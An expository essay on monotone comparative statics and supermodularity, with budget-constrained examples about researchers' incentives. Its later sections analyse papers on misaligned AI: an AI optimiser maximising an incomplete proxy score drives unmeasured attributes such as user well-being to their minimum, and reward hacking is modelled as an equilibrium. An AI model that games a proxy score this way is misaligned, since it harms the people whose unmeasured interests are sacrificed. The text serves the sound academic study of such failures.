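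Quah and Strulovici relax single crossing by ignoring some comparisons. Their *interval dominance order* requires a move from x up to x″ to remain worthwhile under the new objective only if, under the old one, x″ is at least as good as every option between them. In the plant example, capacity 10 beats capacity 40 when demand is low, so the troublesome comparison between 40 and nothing is ignored. For a single choice variable, under a mild regularity condition, interval dominance is necessary and sufficient for the optimum to rise on every interval of options.

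The interval dominance order also has a derivative test. A new objective g dominates the old objective f if g′(x) ≥ α(x)f′(x) for some positive, nondecreasing function α. Quah and Strulovici use this to show that a more patient decision maker never stops a project earlier. Suppose that continuing for another year brings in 3, and continuing for a second year loses 4. A decision maker who gives the second year half weight gains 1 from continuing for both years, while one who gives it full weight loses 1. Greater patience turns the gain into a loss, so single crossing fails. But both decision makers would rather stop after the first year, so interval dominance places no condition on this comparison.

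Interval dominance guarantees less when there are several choice variables. *Comparative Statics with the Interval Dominance Order* (Quah and Strulovici, 2007) shows that the order by itself guarantees only that the variables cannot all fall together, so an unmeasured attribute could still fall while the score rises. To rule this out, the paper requires at least one of the two objectives to satisfy a weakened form of quasisupermodularity, which likewise does not apply to moves that an intermediate option beats. The feasible set must also be a sublattice that includes everything between any two of its members.

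Another way to require less is to compare sets of optima using a weaker order. In the *weak set order*, a set B is at least as high as A if every member of A has some member of B at or above it, and every member of B has some member of A at or below it. The *strong set order* also requires particular joins and meets to be optimal, which is hard to interpret as a statement about behaviour. *The comparative statics of persuasion* (2022) suggests that the strong order became standard because it gives clean necessity results.

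*Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices* (Che, Kim and Kojima, 2019) extends the Milgrom–Shannon theorem to choice sets that are not lattices. It allows a pair of options to have several minimal upper bounds instead of a single join, and several maximal lower bounds instead of a single meet. The theory can then be applied to choices between lotteries, which generally do not form a lattice when their outcomes have several dimensions. Budget sets pose a different problem because the strong set order does not rank a larger budget above a smaller one. *Directional Monotone Comparative Statics* (Barthel and Sabarwal, 2017) uses an order of intermediate strength that does.

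### How little a ranking can rule out

*Supermodularity and preferences* (Chambers and Echenique, 2009) shows that a test for complementarity based on how someone ranks plans often has no power. Suppose the plans form a finite lattice and more is never worse. Then a ranking has a supermodular *representation*, meaning a supermodular function that assigns higher numbers to better plans, exactly when it is quasisupermodular. If more is always strictly better, the ranking is automatically quasisupermodular, so it always has a supermodular representation.

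Doubling values by rank shows why. The lowest-ranked plans get the value 2, the next-lowest 4, the next 8, and so on, with equal values for ties. If each of two plans is higher than the other in some attribute, their join is higher than both, so if more is always better, it must rank above both. Its value is then at least twice that of the better plan, and so at least the sum of the two plans' values. Since the meet's value is positive, the join and meet together are worth more than the two plans, as supermodularity requires. For example, suppose the paper and depth are worth 2 each alone and 3 together, and having neither is worth 0. These values are submodular, but the construction replaces them with 4 for each alone, 8 for both and 2 for neither, which are supermodular and rank the plans identically.

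The construction needs a finite set, but Chambers and Echenique cite a similar result by LiCalzi (1990) for smooth functions. The exponential of kf has the cross derivative

keᵏᶠ(∂²f/∂a∂y + k(∂f/∂a)(∂f/∂y)).

If both slopes are positive throughout a closed and bounded range, a large enough k makes this positive whatever the sign of the original interaction. In *Infinite Supermodularity and Preferences*, Chateauneuf, Vergopoulos and Zhang show that on a finite lattice such rankings also have representations that satisfy a much stronger version of supermodularity, with inequalities for any number of plans at once, so a ranking of this kind cannot be used to distinguish the stronger property from the ordinary one.

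Chambers and Echenique show that if any utility function that values more of each good can explain a record of a consumer's purchases from various budgets, a supermodular one can too. Such a record can therefore reject supermodularity only when combined with another assumption, such as concavity. In their example, a consumer buys the bundle (1,2) at prices of 2 and 1.1, and then (2,1) at prices of 2.1 and 1. The consumer could have bought (1.5,1) the first time and (1.5,2) the second, with money left over in both cases. But a consumer with a concave, supermodular utility who prefers (1,2) to (1.5,1) must also prefer (1.5,2) to (2,1). This is because concavity makes the last half unit of the first good worth no more than the half unit before it, and supermodularity makes the extra unit of the second good worth at least as much when there is more of the first. The second purchase contradicts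 that preference, so no utility that is both concave and supermodular can explain the purchases, although a utility with either property alone can.

Rankings are more informative when more is not always better. Suppose a committee promotes anyone who has an extra paper, deeper work or both, and a candidate cares only about promotion. The candidate is indifferent among these three plans and prefers each of them to neither. Any function that represents this ranking gives the first three plans the same value and the fourth a lower one, so it violates supermodularity. The effort that activities require can have a similar effect. If a researcher prefers either activity alone to both and to neither, no supermodular function can represent the ranking. But to find this out, an observer must learn how the researcher ranks plans they would not normally choose.

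Quasisupermodularity is also strictly weaker than having a supermodular representation. An example by Milgrom and Shannon, which Chambers and Echenique reproduce, has a variable with two levels and another with four:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| High | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

The ranking is quasisupermodular. For a supermodular function u with the same ranking, the inequality for columns 1 and 2 is

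u(High, 2) + u(Low, 1) ≥ u(High, 1) + u(Low, 2).

The inequality for columns 3 and 4 is

u(High, 4) + u(Low, 3) ≥ u(High, 3) + u(Low, 4).

Adding them and cancelling the tied plans leaves u(High, 2) ≥ u(High, 3), which contradicts the table. No such function exists.

### When the numbers matter

Supermodularity matters again when payoffs are in units that can be added, such as money. The researcher in the earlier example values the paper and depth at 2 each alone and 3 together. Suppose the paper costs 2.5 and depth costs 1.5. With no reward, the best plan is depth alone, for a net gain of 0.5. If the university pays 2 for the paper, the best plan becomes the paper alone, for a net gain of 1.5. Now suppose that both together are worth 5 instead of 3, which leaves the ranking of the benefits unchanged. The researcher then does both, with or without the reward. The ranking of the benefits is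 therefore not enough to predict whether payment would drive out depth.

The ordinal theory still applies to the researcher's ranking of plans after costs, but that ranking changes with costs and rewards. Chambers and Echenique note that Topkis, Milgrom, Shannon and others had earlier characterised supermodularity by what happens when each component of the plan has its own price, added or subtracted. For optimal choices to rise with those rewards at all prices, the benefits must be supermodular, and quasisupermodularity is not enough. Single crossing can fail when an optimiser averages payoffs over uncertain outcomes, a problem Quah and Strulovici (2010) address in *Aggregating the Single Crossing Property*.

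Totals across people depend on the numbers too. Chambers and Echenique point to Gary Becker's model of marriage, in which each couple produces a surplus that depends on a trait of each partner, such as height. If the surplus is supermodular, matching the tallest man with the tallest woman, and so on down, gives the largest total. This can fail if the surplus merely increases with height. Suppose two short partners produce 0, a mixed couple 2 and two tall partners 3. Two mixed couples then produce 4, while a tall couple and a short couple produce 3.

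Increasing changes to the scales of the individual variables, by contrast, preserve supermodularity. Suppose f(a, y) is supermodular, and write a = φ(u) and y = ψ(v), where φ and ψ are increasing functions. Because φ and ψ preserve order, joins remain joins and meets remain meets, so f(φ(u), ψ(v)) is supermodular in u and v. For smooth functions, the relabelling multiplies the cross derivative by φ′(u)ψ′(v), which cannot be negative. If a = eᵘ and y = eᵛ, for example, the product ay becomes eᵘ⁺ᵛ, which is still supermodular. Measuring both inputs in logarithms preserves their complementarity, whereas taking the logarithm of the output removes it. A test can therefore use a measure that orders an attribute's values correctly even if its units are arbitrary.

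The relabelling must treat each variable separately. The function −(a − y)² has a cross derivative of 2, so a and y are complements. But if we describe each plan by a and the difference z = y − a, the function becomes −z², in which a and z do not interact. Similarly, two people observing the same researcher can disagree about whether significance complements the number of papers if one records the total significance of the work and the other records its significance per paper.

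## Limited resources

Topkis's theorem does not apply to an optimiser with limited resources, however strongly the attributes complement each other in the objective, because a budget set is not a sublattice. Suppose measured effort a and the unmeasured attribute y share two days of work, so that a + y ≤ 2. The plans (2,0) and (0,2) are both feasible, but their join, (2,2), would take four days. The AI system in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* also acts under a resource constraint.

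### A fixed budget

In the quadratic example with γ = 0.5, raising θ from 1 to 2 increased both a and y when resources were unlimited. With a budget of a + y ≤ 2, both of those plans are out of reach, and the best feasible plan uses the whole budget. Substituting y = 2 − a into the objective gives (θ + 2)a − 1.5a², which is highest at a = (θ + 2)/3. Raising θ from 1 to 2 now increases a from 1 to about 1.33 and reduces y from 1 to about 0.67.

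The complementarity still operates, since the increase in a adds about 0.17 to the marginal return to y. But the higher reward also makes time more valuable, raising the marginal value of the budget at the optimum from 0.5 to 1 per unit. Time spent on y must now yield that higher return, so the optimiser cuts y until its marginal return reaches 1.

With only two attributes and a budget that is fully used before and after the change, a higher θ cannot raise y, however strongly the attributes complement each other. As shown earlier, a higher θ never lowers a for any fixed feasible set. Since y gets whatever a leaves of the budget, y falls if a rises and otherwise stays the same. Quah, in *The Comparative Statics of Constrained Optimization Problems*, proves the result about a without requiring rewards to be proportional to a. The proof requires only that a higher θ never reduces the extra pay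 from a higher a, so the result also covers bonuses paid at thresholds.

Stronger complementarity reduces the loss. While the budget binds, each unit increase in θ lowers y by 1/(2(1 + γ)), which is one-third when γ = 0.5 and 1 when γ = −0.5.

The argument also depends on the budget binding at both rewards. The table gives the optimal plans for γ = 0.5 under several budgets.

| Budget | a, y at θ = 1 | a, y at θ = 2 |
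|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 1 | 1.33, 0.67 |
| 4 | 2, 2 | 2.33, 1.67 |
| 5 | 2, 2 | 2.83, 2.17 |
| 6 or more | 2, 2 | 3.33, 2.67 |

With a budget of 5, the optimiser leaves one unit unused at θ = 1 and uses it when the reward rises, so y increases, though by less than it would with unlimited resources. The response of y switches from a decrease to an increase as the budget passes about 4.67. Two researchers with identical objectives could therefore respond to the same bonus in opposite ways because only one had spare time.

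### Three or more attributes

With a third attribute, a and y can rise together if the optimiser takes the resources from somewhere else. Let z be the time a researcher spends on teaching, and suppose the objective is

θa + y + z + 0.5ay − (a² + y²)/2 − z²/8,

with a + y + z ≤ 4. At θ = 1 the best plan (a, y, z) is (1, 1, 2). At θ = 2 it is about (1.83, 1.17, 1). The significance of the research rises with the paper count, and teaching falls by half.

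The result depends on how quickly the marginal return to teaching rises as the researcher cuts z. In this objective, each unit cut raises that return by only 0.25, so the researcher can take a lot of time from teaching before it becomes too valuable to cut further. If we replace the terms in z with 2.5z − z²/2, the plan at θ = 1 is still (1, 1, 2), but each unit cut now raises the marginal return by 1. The plan at θ = 2 becomes about (1.53, 0.87, 1.6), and y falls. In this family of examples, y rises with θ exactly when γ exceeds the rate at which the marginal return to z rises as z falls.

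Hicks and Allen found the same arithmetic for a consumer who is compensated to stay at the same utility. When one good becomes cheaper, the consumer can also take more of a second good, but only by giving up some of a third. In *Value and Capital*, Hicks adds that, with any number of goods, all but one could in theory complement each other and substitute for the one left out. He thought it more likely that each good has a few complements and is a mild substitute for most other things. So if a target's score rises on a fully used budget, something else that draws on the budget must have fallen. An auditor who finds one unmeasured attribute that rose has not shown that the target did no damage.

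### When the budget grows

If θ stays at 2 and the budget in the two-attribute example increases from 2 to 4, the choice moves from about (1.33, 0.67) to about (2.33, 1.67), so both attributes rise.

The Milgrom–Shannon theorem cannot explain this result, because it requires the new set to be higher in the strong set order. The join of (2,0), from the smaller budget set, and (0,4), from the larger one, is (2,4), which costs 6, more than either budget. Quah observes that economists have mostly used the theory to study changes in the objective, because the strong set order requirement excludes many ordinary changes in constraints, including a rise in a consumer's income.

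In 2007 Quah published a theory for such cases that uses a weaker ranking of feasible sets, the *C-flexible set order*. To apply it to y, take a plan from the smaller set and a plan from the larger set that has less y, such as (0,2) and (3,1). The strong set order would require the smaller set to contain their meet, (0,1), and the larger set to contain their join, (3,2), which costs 5. Quah's order lets us add some a to the meet and take the same amount away from the join. Shifting one unit gives (1,1), which costs 2, and (2,2), which costs 4, so each plan fits its budget. The two original plans and the two new ones form a parallelogram instead of the rectangle that the strong set order would require.

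Barthel and Sabarwal prove that a suitable shift exists for any two budgets at the same prices, provided that the goods are divisible. The shift adds as much to the cost of one plan as it removes from the cost of the other, so the total cost stays the same and is no more than the two budgets combined. If the first new plan uses up exactly the smaller budget, the second must fit within the larger one.

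Because this order ranks more pairs of sets, the objective has to satisfy a stronger condition. Moving from (1,1) to (0,2) gives up a unit of a for a unit of y. Moving from (3,1) to (2,2) makes the same exchange when a is more plentiful. These four points form a parallelogram. Quah requires that, for every such parallelogram, if the exchange raises the objective in the first case, it also does so in the second.

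Supermodularity ensures only that the extra unit of y is worth at least as much when a is higher. But the optimiser also loses a unit of a, and going from 3 to 2 must lower the objective by no more than going from 1 to 0. This follows if the objective is concave in a, so that each further unit of a adds no more than the one before. With more than two attributes, Quah's sufficient condition for y to rise is that the objective is supermodular and concave in every direction that increases some of the other attributes while holding y fixed. The objective need not be concave in y itself.

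The objective a² + 3y + 0.5ay shows why concavity is needed. Its cross derivative is positive, so a and y are complements, but each further unit of a adds more value than the last. With a budget of 2, the best plan (a, y) is (0,2), worth 6, while (2,0) is worth 4. With a budget of 4, the best plan is (4,0), worth 16, while (0,4) is worth 12, so doubling the budget reduces y from 2 to 0 despite the complementarity.

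The proof of Quah's theorem resembles the earlier ones. Suppose an optimal plan under the smaller budget has more y than an optimal plan under the larger one. The shifted meet was available under the smaller budget, so exchanging a for y was worthwhile there. By the condition on the objective, the exchange is also worthwhile under the larger budget, so the shifted join must be optimal too, and it has at least as much y as the plan from the smaller budget. Quah also proves the converse. If the condition fails, y falls between some pair of feasible sets that the new order ranks, although those sets need not be budget sets.

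For ordinary budgets, the 2007 conditions are sufficient but stronger than necessary. In *Comparative statics with linear objectives*, Dziewulski and Quah (2021) find the exact condition, which they call the parallelogram property, under which every good rises with the budget at all prices. Their result applies to a continuous, quasiconcave utility function under which the consumer always spends the whole budget. Suppose bundle A reaches a given utility and bundle B reaches a higher one. There must be two bundles, A′ and B′, that reach the same utilities as A and B respectively and have the same combined contents as A and B. A′ must contain no more of any good than B, and B′ must contain no less of any good than A. The property always holds if scaling all bundles in the same proportion leaves their ranking unchanged.

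### Other ways to gain resources

A budget can also go further because the score takes fewer resources to produce. Quah's *Supplement* to the 2007 article shows why this case is different when there are two attributes. The theorem implies a rise in y only if the larger feasible set does not require giving up more a for an extra unit of y. Suppose that software halves the time needed for each paper, so the constraint changes from a + y ≤ 2 to a/2 + y ≤ 2. Every previously feasible plan remains feasible, but each extra unit of y now requires giving up two units of a instead of one.

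The effect on y can then go either way. If the objective is √a + √y, which is concave and has no interaction between a and y, the software lowers y, moving the best plan from (1, 1) to about (2.67, 0.67). In the quadratic example with γ = 0.5 and θ = 2, it raises y, moving the plan from about (1.33, 0.67) to (2, 1). When the objective is a sum of separate concave terms, Quah's condition for the other attributes to fall is that the ratio −xu″(x)/u′(x) is less than 1 for each term u(x). For √x the ratio is ½.

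When goods come only in whole units, a larger budget may also not raise every attribute. Barthel and Sabarwal show that under their order, a budget of 2 does not rank above a budget of 1 when there are three indivisible goods that each cost 1. For example, suppose the goods are a replication study, a new instrument and a technician to run the instrument. A laboratory values the replication at 3, and the instrument and technician at 10 together but at nothing separately. These values are supermodular. With a budget of 1 the laboratory pays for the replication, but with a budget of 2 it drops the replication, buys the instrument and hires the technician.

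### Separating the reward from the budget in a test

Suppose a university raises θ from 1 to 2 and the research budget from 2 to 4 in the same year. In the quadratic example, the plan moves from (1, 1) to about (2.33, 1.67). The stronger reward alone would lower y, the unmeasured attribute, by a third of a unit, but the larger budget raises it by one unit. The budget must grow to at least 2.67 to keep y from falling. An evaluator who compared the two years might wrongly conclude that stronger rewards improve y.

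Both a and y can rise with the budget even when they are substitutes, so a joint rise does not show whether they are complements. For example, when θ = 1 and they are substitutes with γ = −0.5, raising the budget from 0.5 to 1 moves the plan from (0.25, 0.25) to (0.5, 0.5). Concavity alone makes it optimal to split the extra resources. A fall in y on a fixed budget is not evidence that they are substitutes either, since it also occurs when they are complements with γ = 0.5.

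Anyone testing whether a stronger reward harms an attribute must therefore state whether resources were fixed or could grow, and whether the optimiser was already using all of them. Checking what extra money was officially for is not enough. If the university in the example had restricted the two additional units to measured effort, the optimiser would still have chosen about (2.33, 1.67) by moving its own resources from a to y.

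Some rewards also change the budget. When Australian universities passed publication money on to the departments that had earned it, those departments had a reason to write papers and more to spend on research. An experimenter could separate the two effects by varying the payment per paper while holding staff and hours fixed, and varying staff and hours while holding the payment fixed. The first comparison would predict the effect of a bonus that brings no new resources, and the second the effect of a grant with no target.

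## Objectives that leave an attribute out

In most of the earlier examples, the optimiser had some interest of its own in the unmeasured attribute, as a researcher may enjoy doing significant work. An AI system that pursues a score may have no such interest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, models such an optimiser and concludes that the attributes missing from its score fall as far as they can. This conclusion depends on an assumption about costs. Where the assumption fails, an unmeasured attribute can rise with the score.

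### A score on fewer attributes

In the model, a state of the world is a list q = (q₁, …, q_L) giving the levels of L attributes. People's utility U(q) is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. A state is feasible if no attribute is below its lower bound bᵢ and if C(q) ≤ 0, where the cost function C is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. The score depends on only J of the attributes, with J < L, and is strictly increasing in each of those. The optimiser starts from some feasible state and can follow any path through feasible states along which the score approaches its highest feasible value.

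Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and U is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure but well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designer includes only revenue and engagement in the score.

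Suppose the score is the sum of revenue and engagement. Revenue and engagement both start at 1, while diversity and well-being both start at 7, and no attribute can go below zero. The optimiser uses all the available resources to raise revenue and engagement together.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
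| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Utility rises at first because revenue and engagement are scarce and easy to increase. By the time the score reaches 14, utility has returned to its starting level, and gaining the last 1% of the score uses up all the remaining diversity and well-being. In the paper's own simulation, utility eventually falls below its starting level whichever two attributes the score includes.

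By Theorem 1, if the path settles at a state q* under any score of this type, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. To prove it, suppose some omitted attribute k were above its bound at q*. Cutting k slightly would leave the score unchanged and reduce the cost, because C is strictly increasing. Since C is continuous, the optimiser could then raise some measured attribute slightly and stay within the limit. This would raise the score, so q* could not have been the state with the highest score.

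The proof does not use U, so an omitted attribute ends at its lower bound however strongly it complements the measured ones in what people value. Neth (2026) points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that, for the same reason, the theorem also covers a score based on something people do not value at all but adopted because it used to go together with something they do value.

Topkis's theorem does not help here, because a strictly increasing cost makes the feasible set a kind of budget set, which is generally not a sublattice.

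### How much people can lose

An attribute at its lower bound may be a disaster or a minor loss, depending on where the bound is and how much the attribute matters. Theorem 2 covers the disasters, under a condition Neth calls *Compactness*: for every number u, the states with C(q) ≤ 0 and U(q) ≥ u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, states far enough away in any direction either violate C(q) ≤ 0 or have utility below u. The attributes' lower bounds don't restrict this set. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that Compactness holds if and only if, for every u, every continuous, strictly increasing score that omits at least one attribute, and every omitted attribute k, maximising the score eventually brings utility down to u or less whenever k's lower bound is low enough.

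The left-to-right proof extends the argument for Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that one state has the highest score among the feasible states worth at least u. If the lower bound leaves room to cut k from that state, the optimiser can do so and raise a measured attribute, reaching a higher score than any feasible state worth at least u. An optimiser that keeps approaching the highest feasible score must therefore end up among states worth less than u. The converse proof constructs, for a case where Compactness fails, a score and a path along which the score rises as far as possible while utility keeps returning to u or more. The path moves between states worth at least u through their meets, which are always feasible.

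Neth illustrates the theorem with a two-attribute example. Utility is x + y, the score is x, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. If neither attribute can go below zero, maximising the score gives y = 0 and x ≈ 4.25. If y could fall to −10, x would rise only to about 4.32 and utility would be about −5.68. Lowering the bound on y further reduces utility almost one for one, since x can never exceed 4.33.

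Compactness fails when trading the omitted attribute for the scored one remains worthwhile however far the trade goes. In another of Neth's examples, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, utility is x + 2y and the score is y. Giving up a unit of x allows one more unit of y, which adds twice as much utility, so maximising the score also maximises utility.

The recommendation example is milder than Theorem 2 might suggest. A sum of squares increases with an attribute only while the attribute is positive. Below zero, cutting the attribute further would use resources instead of freeing them, so an optimiser with this score gains nothing by doing so. Utility therefore settles at 14.14 even if the lower bounds are far below zero.

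Neth raises two objections to Compactness as an account of when scores do harm. It is too weak because it guarantees harm only when the lower bounds on the attributes are low enough, and the actual bounds may not be. For example, with utility x + y, the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and bounds at zero, an optimiser that starts at (2,2) raises utility from 4 to 4.25 by maximising x alone. Compactness is also too strong because it excludes every utility function with a floor. If utility can never fall below some level, every state that satisfies the constraint is worth at least that level, and these states extend downwards without limit. Yet harm can still occur when utility has a floor. Replacing x + y with 1/(1 + e⁻⁽ˣ⁺ʸ⁾), which always lies between 0 and 1, leaves the ranking of states and the optimiser's behaviour unchanged, but Compactness no longer holds. Compactness therefore depends on the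 scale of utility, as supermodularity does, even though neither the harm nor the choices do.

Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every feasible state with the highest utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound. Theorem 1 then implies that a state that maximises the score cannot have the highest utility. *Actual Balance* requires that some omitted attribute starts above its lower bound, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its bound is worse than the starting state. Maximising the score must then eventually leave people worse off than if the optimiser had done nothing.

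In the example with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, the best state has x and y both at about 3.32 and a utility of 6.64, so Minimal Balance holds. Actual Balance holds for a start at (3,3), where utility falls from 6 to 4.25, but fails for a start at (2,2). Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on how states rank, so neither needs a cardinal scale. Neth also measures the loss relative to the best state and to the start. Relative to the best state, the loss is about 2.40, which is the most utility anyone should give up to measure y and pursue true utility instead. Relative to the start, there is a loss of 1.75 from (3,3) and a gain of 0.25 from (2,2).

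Neth illustrates Actual Balance with a department that maximises its publication count. The department might reasonably accept slightly less significant papers in exchange for many more of them, but if significance fell to its minimum, no number of papers would make up for it. This is plausible, but it is already close to the conclusion. Actual Balance assumes that losing the attribute completely would be worse than the status quo, so the argument only needs to add that the optimiser will lose it completely. Theorem 1 shows this only for the long run. Australian academics increased their output even in the best journals while universities were paid by the paper. Five years of data cannot refute a theorem about a limit, but they give some reason to question whether researchers were heading for that limit at all.

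Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies within the model. If the optimiser can hold every omitted attribute at its present level, and the score values the measured attributes as people do, any gain in the score is a gain in utility. Alternatively, people can keep changing the score. An attribute's *sensitivity* is the utility that a small increase adds, divided by the resources the increase uses. At the start of the recommendation example, it is 0.5 for revenue and about 0.07 for diversity. A score based on the most sensitive attributes raises utility for a while, as long as the optimiser wastes no resources. People must step in by the time the sensitivities are equal, which in this example is when every attribute is at 5. Neth replies that anyone who could measure all these sensitivities would hardly need a proxy. He more modestly advises stopping when things get worse, though someone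 must still notice the decline.

### Scores that include everything

If the missing attribute is added to the score, its neglect is no longer guaranteed, but it can still fall to its minimum. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) studies scores that rise strictly with every attribute people value but may trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. The paper calls such a score a *tradeoff proxy*, and calls it η-catastrophic if the expected value to people ends at or below η as the optimiser becomes more powerful, whatever the starting point and optimisation method.

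Cross and colleagues prove (Theorem 6.1) that when the feasible set is bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists if and only if some state on the Pareto frontier is worth η or less to people. The Pareto frontier consists of the states from which no attribute can rise without another falling. The "only if" direction holds because a score that increases with every attribute can reach its maximum only on the frontier. For the "if" direction, they take any frontier state and construct a score that has its unique maximum there. With two attributes, the score's contour through that state looks like a right angle opened slightly, and its corner is the only point where it touches the feasible set.

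In Neth's example, the worst frontier states are the two ends, worth 4.25. The score 19x + y is enough to send the optimiser to the end where y is zero, even though it includes y. Smaller errors lose much less value. A score of 2x + y leads to a state worth 6.47 and 3x + y to one worth 6.23, compared with the best possible 6.64. Both are better than staying at the starting point, (3,3).

Cross and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an AI system that runs a restaurant and whose objective depends on the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. A score can rise with both and still be highest where the system sacrifices satisfaction entirely. The worst feasible state can be the outcome only if the feasible set has an unusual shape, with a state that ranks neither above nor below any other. A rhombus whose sides all slope downwards to the right has two such states, its top-left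 and bottom-right corners. Neth's feasible set has none, so no score that rises with both attributes is highest at its worst state, (0,0).

The theorem shows that bad scores exist but not how likely a designer is to choose one, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge. Leaving out an attribute is a different kind of error because, under the assumptions of Theorem 1, every score that omits y drives y to its minimum, whereas a score that includes y does so only if its weights are far enough off.

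### Does the model assume the trade-off?

Critics of the model have objected that requiring strictly increasing costs assumes the conclusion. If increasing an attribute always uses resources, whatever the levels of the others, then reducing it always frees some, and an optimiser whose objective omits it will always reduce it. But the things people value are often hard to separate, because an optimiser chooses actions, and a single action may change several attributes together. For example, a researcher who checks each result carefully makes the work more reliable and also avoids the delay of a failed review.

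Finite resources force attributes to trade off on the Pareto frontier, but Theorem 1 requires costs to rise with the omitted attribute all the way from its lower bound. Suppose a journal accepts s = a(1 + y/2) of a researcher's papers, where a is the effort of writing and y is the depth of the work. The university counts only acceptances, not depth. The total cost (a² + y²)/2 cannot exceed 1.11.

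| Depth y | Writing effort a | Papers accepted s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.66 |

A researcher who wants a depth of 1 has to give up papers, but one who cares only about the count still chooses a depth of 0.67, because shallower work would lead to fewer acceptances. The cost of 1.78 accepted papers is 1.58 if the work has no depth and 1.11 at the best depth. The cost of reaching a given score therefore falls as y rises from zero, which Theorem 1 rules out.

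*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) reaches a conclusion like Theorem 1's from a different model. The optimiser divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, giving weight λ to the score and 1 − λ to what people value. Wang and Huang prove that dimensions outside the score never receive more effort than would be best for people. For example, suppose two dimensions matter equally to people, each has quality equal to the square root of the effort put into it, and the budget is 10. The best division is 5 and 5. If λ is 0.5 and the score counts only one dimension, at its true value, the optimiser puts 8 into that dimension and 2 into the other.

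This proof also assumes separation, meaning that effort on one dimension does not improve any other. Wang and Huang concede that if the same effort improves several dimensions, as when more reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent, the unmeasured ones may "free-ride" on the measured ones. They maintain that some underinvestment persists as long as the link is imperfect, but their proof does not cover this case. An attribute can also rise with the reward and remain too low, so underinvestment does not show whether it rises.

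### When an omitted attribute rises

Suppose the optimiser maximises

θs(a, y) − c(a, y),

where a is effort, y is the attribute that nobody records, and s is the recorded score, which may depend on y all the same. Three conditions together ensure that y does not fall as θ rises:

- the score s never falls when a or y rises;
- θs − c is supermodular in (a, y) at every θ in the range of interest;
- the feasible set of plans (a, y) is a sublattice.

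These are the conditions of Topkis's theorem. The second and third are its requirements on the choices, and the first provides increasing differences. If a plan (a′, y′) is at least as high as (a, y), the gain from moving up to it is

θ[s(a′, y′) − s(a, y)] − [c(a′, y′) − c(a, y)].

The first bracket cannot be negative, so the gain never falls as θ rises. The set of optimal plans therefore rises in the strong set order.

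The researcher can choose any nonnegative a and y. With s = a(1 + y/2) and c = (a² + y²)/2, the cross derivative of the objective is θ/2, which is positive. For θ below 2, the optimum is a = 4θ/(4 − θ²) and y = 2θ²/(4 − θ²).

| θ | a, y if s = a(1 + y/2) | a, y if s = a |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53, 0.13 | 0.5, 0 |
| 1 | 1.33, 0.67 | 1, 0 |
| 1.5 | 3.43, 2.57 | 1.5, 0 |

Depth grows much faster than the reward, because more writing makes depth more valuable and more depth makes writing more valuable. At θ = 2 this feedback is so strong that no finite plan is best, and only a limit on a or y would stop the expansion. If the university counts submitted papers instead, so that s = a, depth stays at zero. That case also meets the three conditions, since y never falls, but y can rise only if something connects it to the score.

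An attribute that the objective leaves out can still be connected to it through costs. Let y be the care a researcher takes in keeping records, which doesn't affect how many papers a journal accepts but makes each one easier to write. With s = a and c = (a² + y²)/2 − ay/2, the optimum is y = 2θ/3, so higher pay for papers also leads to better records. Theorem 1 does not apply because, at any positive a, raising y slightly from zero reduces the total cost.

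If the score falls as y rises, complementarity may not be enough for y to increase with θ. Suppose each unit of depth delays a paper, so that s = a − y, and the researcher has a private interest in depth that makes the cost (a² + y²)/2 − ay/2 − y. Effort and depth are complements in this objective, yet raising θ from 1 to 2 reduces y from 0.67 to 0 because depth directly lowers the reward.

Whether the second condition holds depends on θ. The cross derivative of the objective is θ times that of the score minus that of the cost, so a stronger reward gives more weight to the interaction in the score. In the example of accepted papers, the score is s = a(1 + y/2). If writing and depth draw on the same concentration, so that the cost is (a² + y²)/2 + ay/2, the cross derivative is (θ − 1)/2. Depth stays at zero until θ reaches 1, and at θ = 1.5 it is 0.4. A university that tested only rewards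 below 1 would conclude that payment does not increase depth. The opposite error, relying on a successful trial at low θ to predict the result at a higher one, is more dangerous. If a and y are complements in the costs but substitutes in producing the score, they may be complements overall under a small reward and substitutes under a large one. A more capable optimiser may also find shortcuts that raise the score without y.

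An attribute can meet all three conditions and still end up lower than people want. Suppose people value each accepted paper at 1 and also value each unit of depth at 1 for its own sake. After counting the researcher's costs, the best plan is 2 accepted papers and a depth of 2. A researcher who receives 1 for each accepted paper and nothing for depth itself chooses a depth of only 0.67.

### Whose complementarity counts

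The three conditions concern the optimiser's objective. People's own values often contain strong complementarities too, as when a large number of papers is worth nothing unless the papers are sound. These complementarities do not protect y if the optimiser's objective leaves them out.

In the earlier example, effort and the attribute were substitutes for the optimiser, with γ = −0.5, and raising θ from 1 to 2 moved (a, y) from (0.67, 0.67) to (2, 0). If people value the sum a + y, their benefit rises from 1.33 to 2, but if they value the product ay, in which the two are complements, it falls from 0.44 to zero. The optimiser behaves identically in both cases. The loss is worse when people value the two as complements, because losing y also destroys the value of a.

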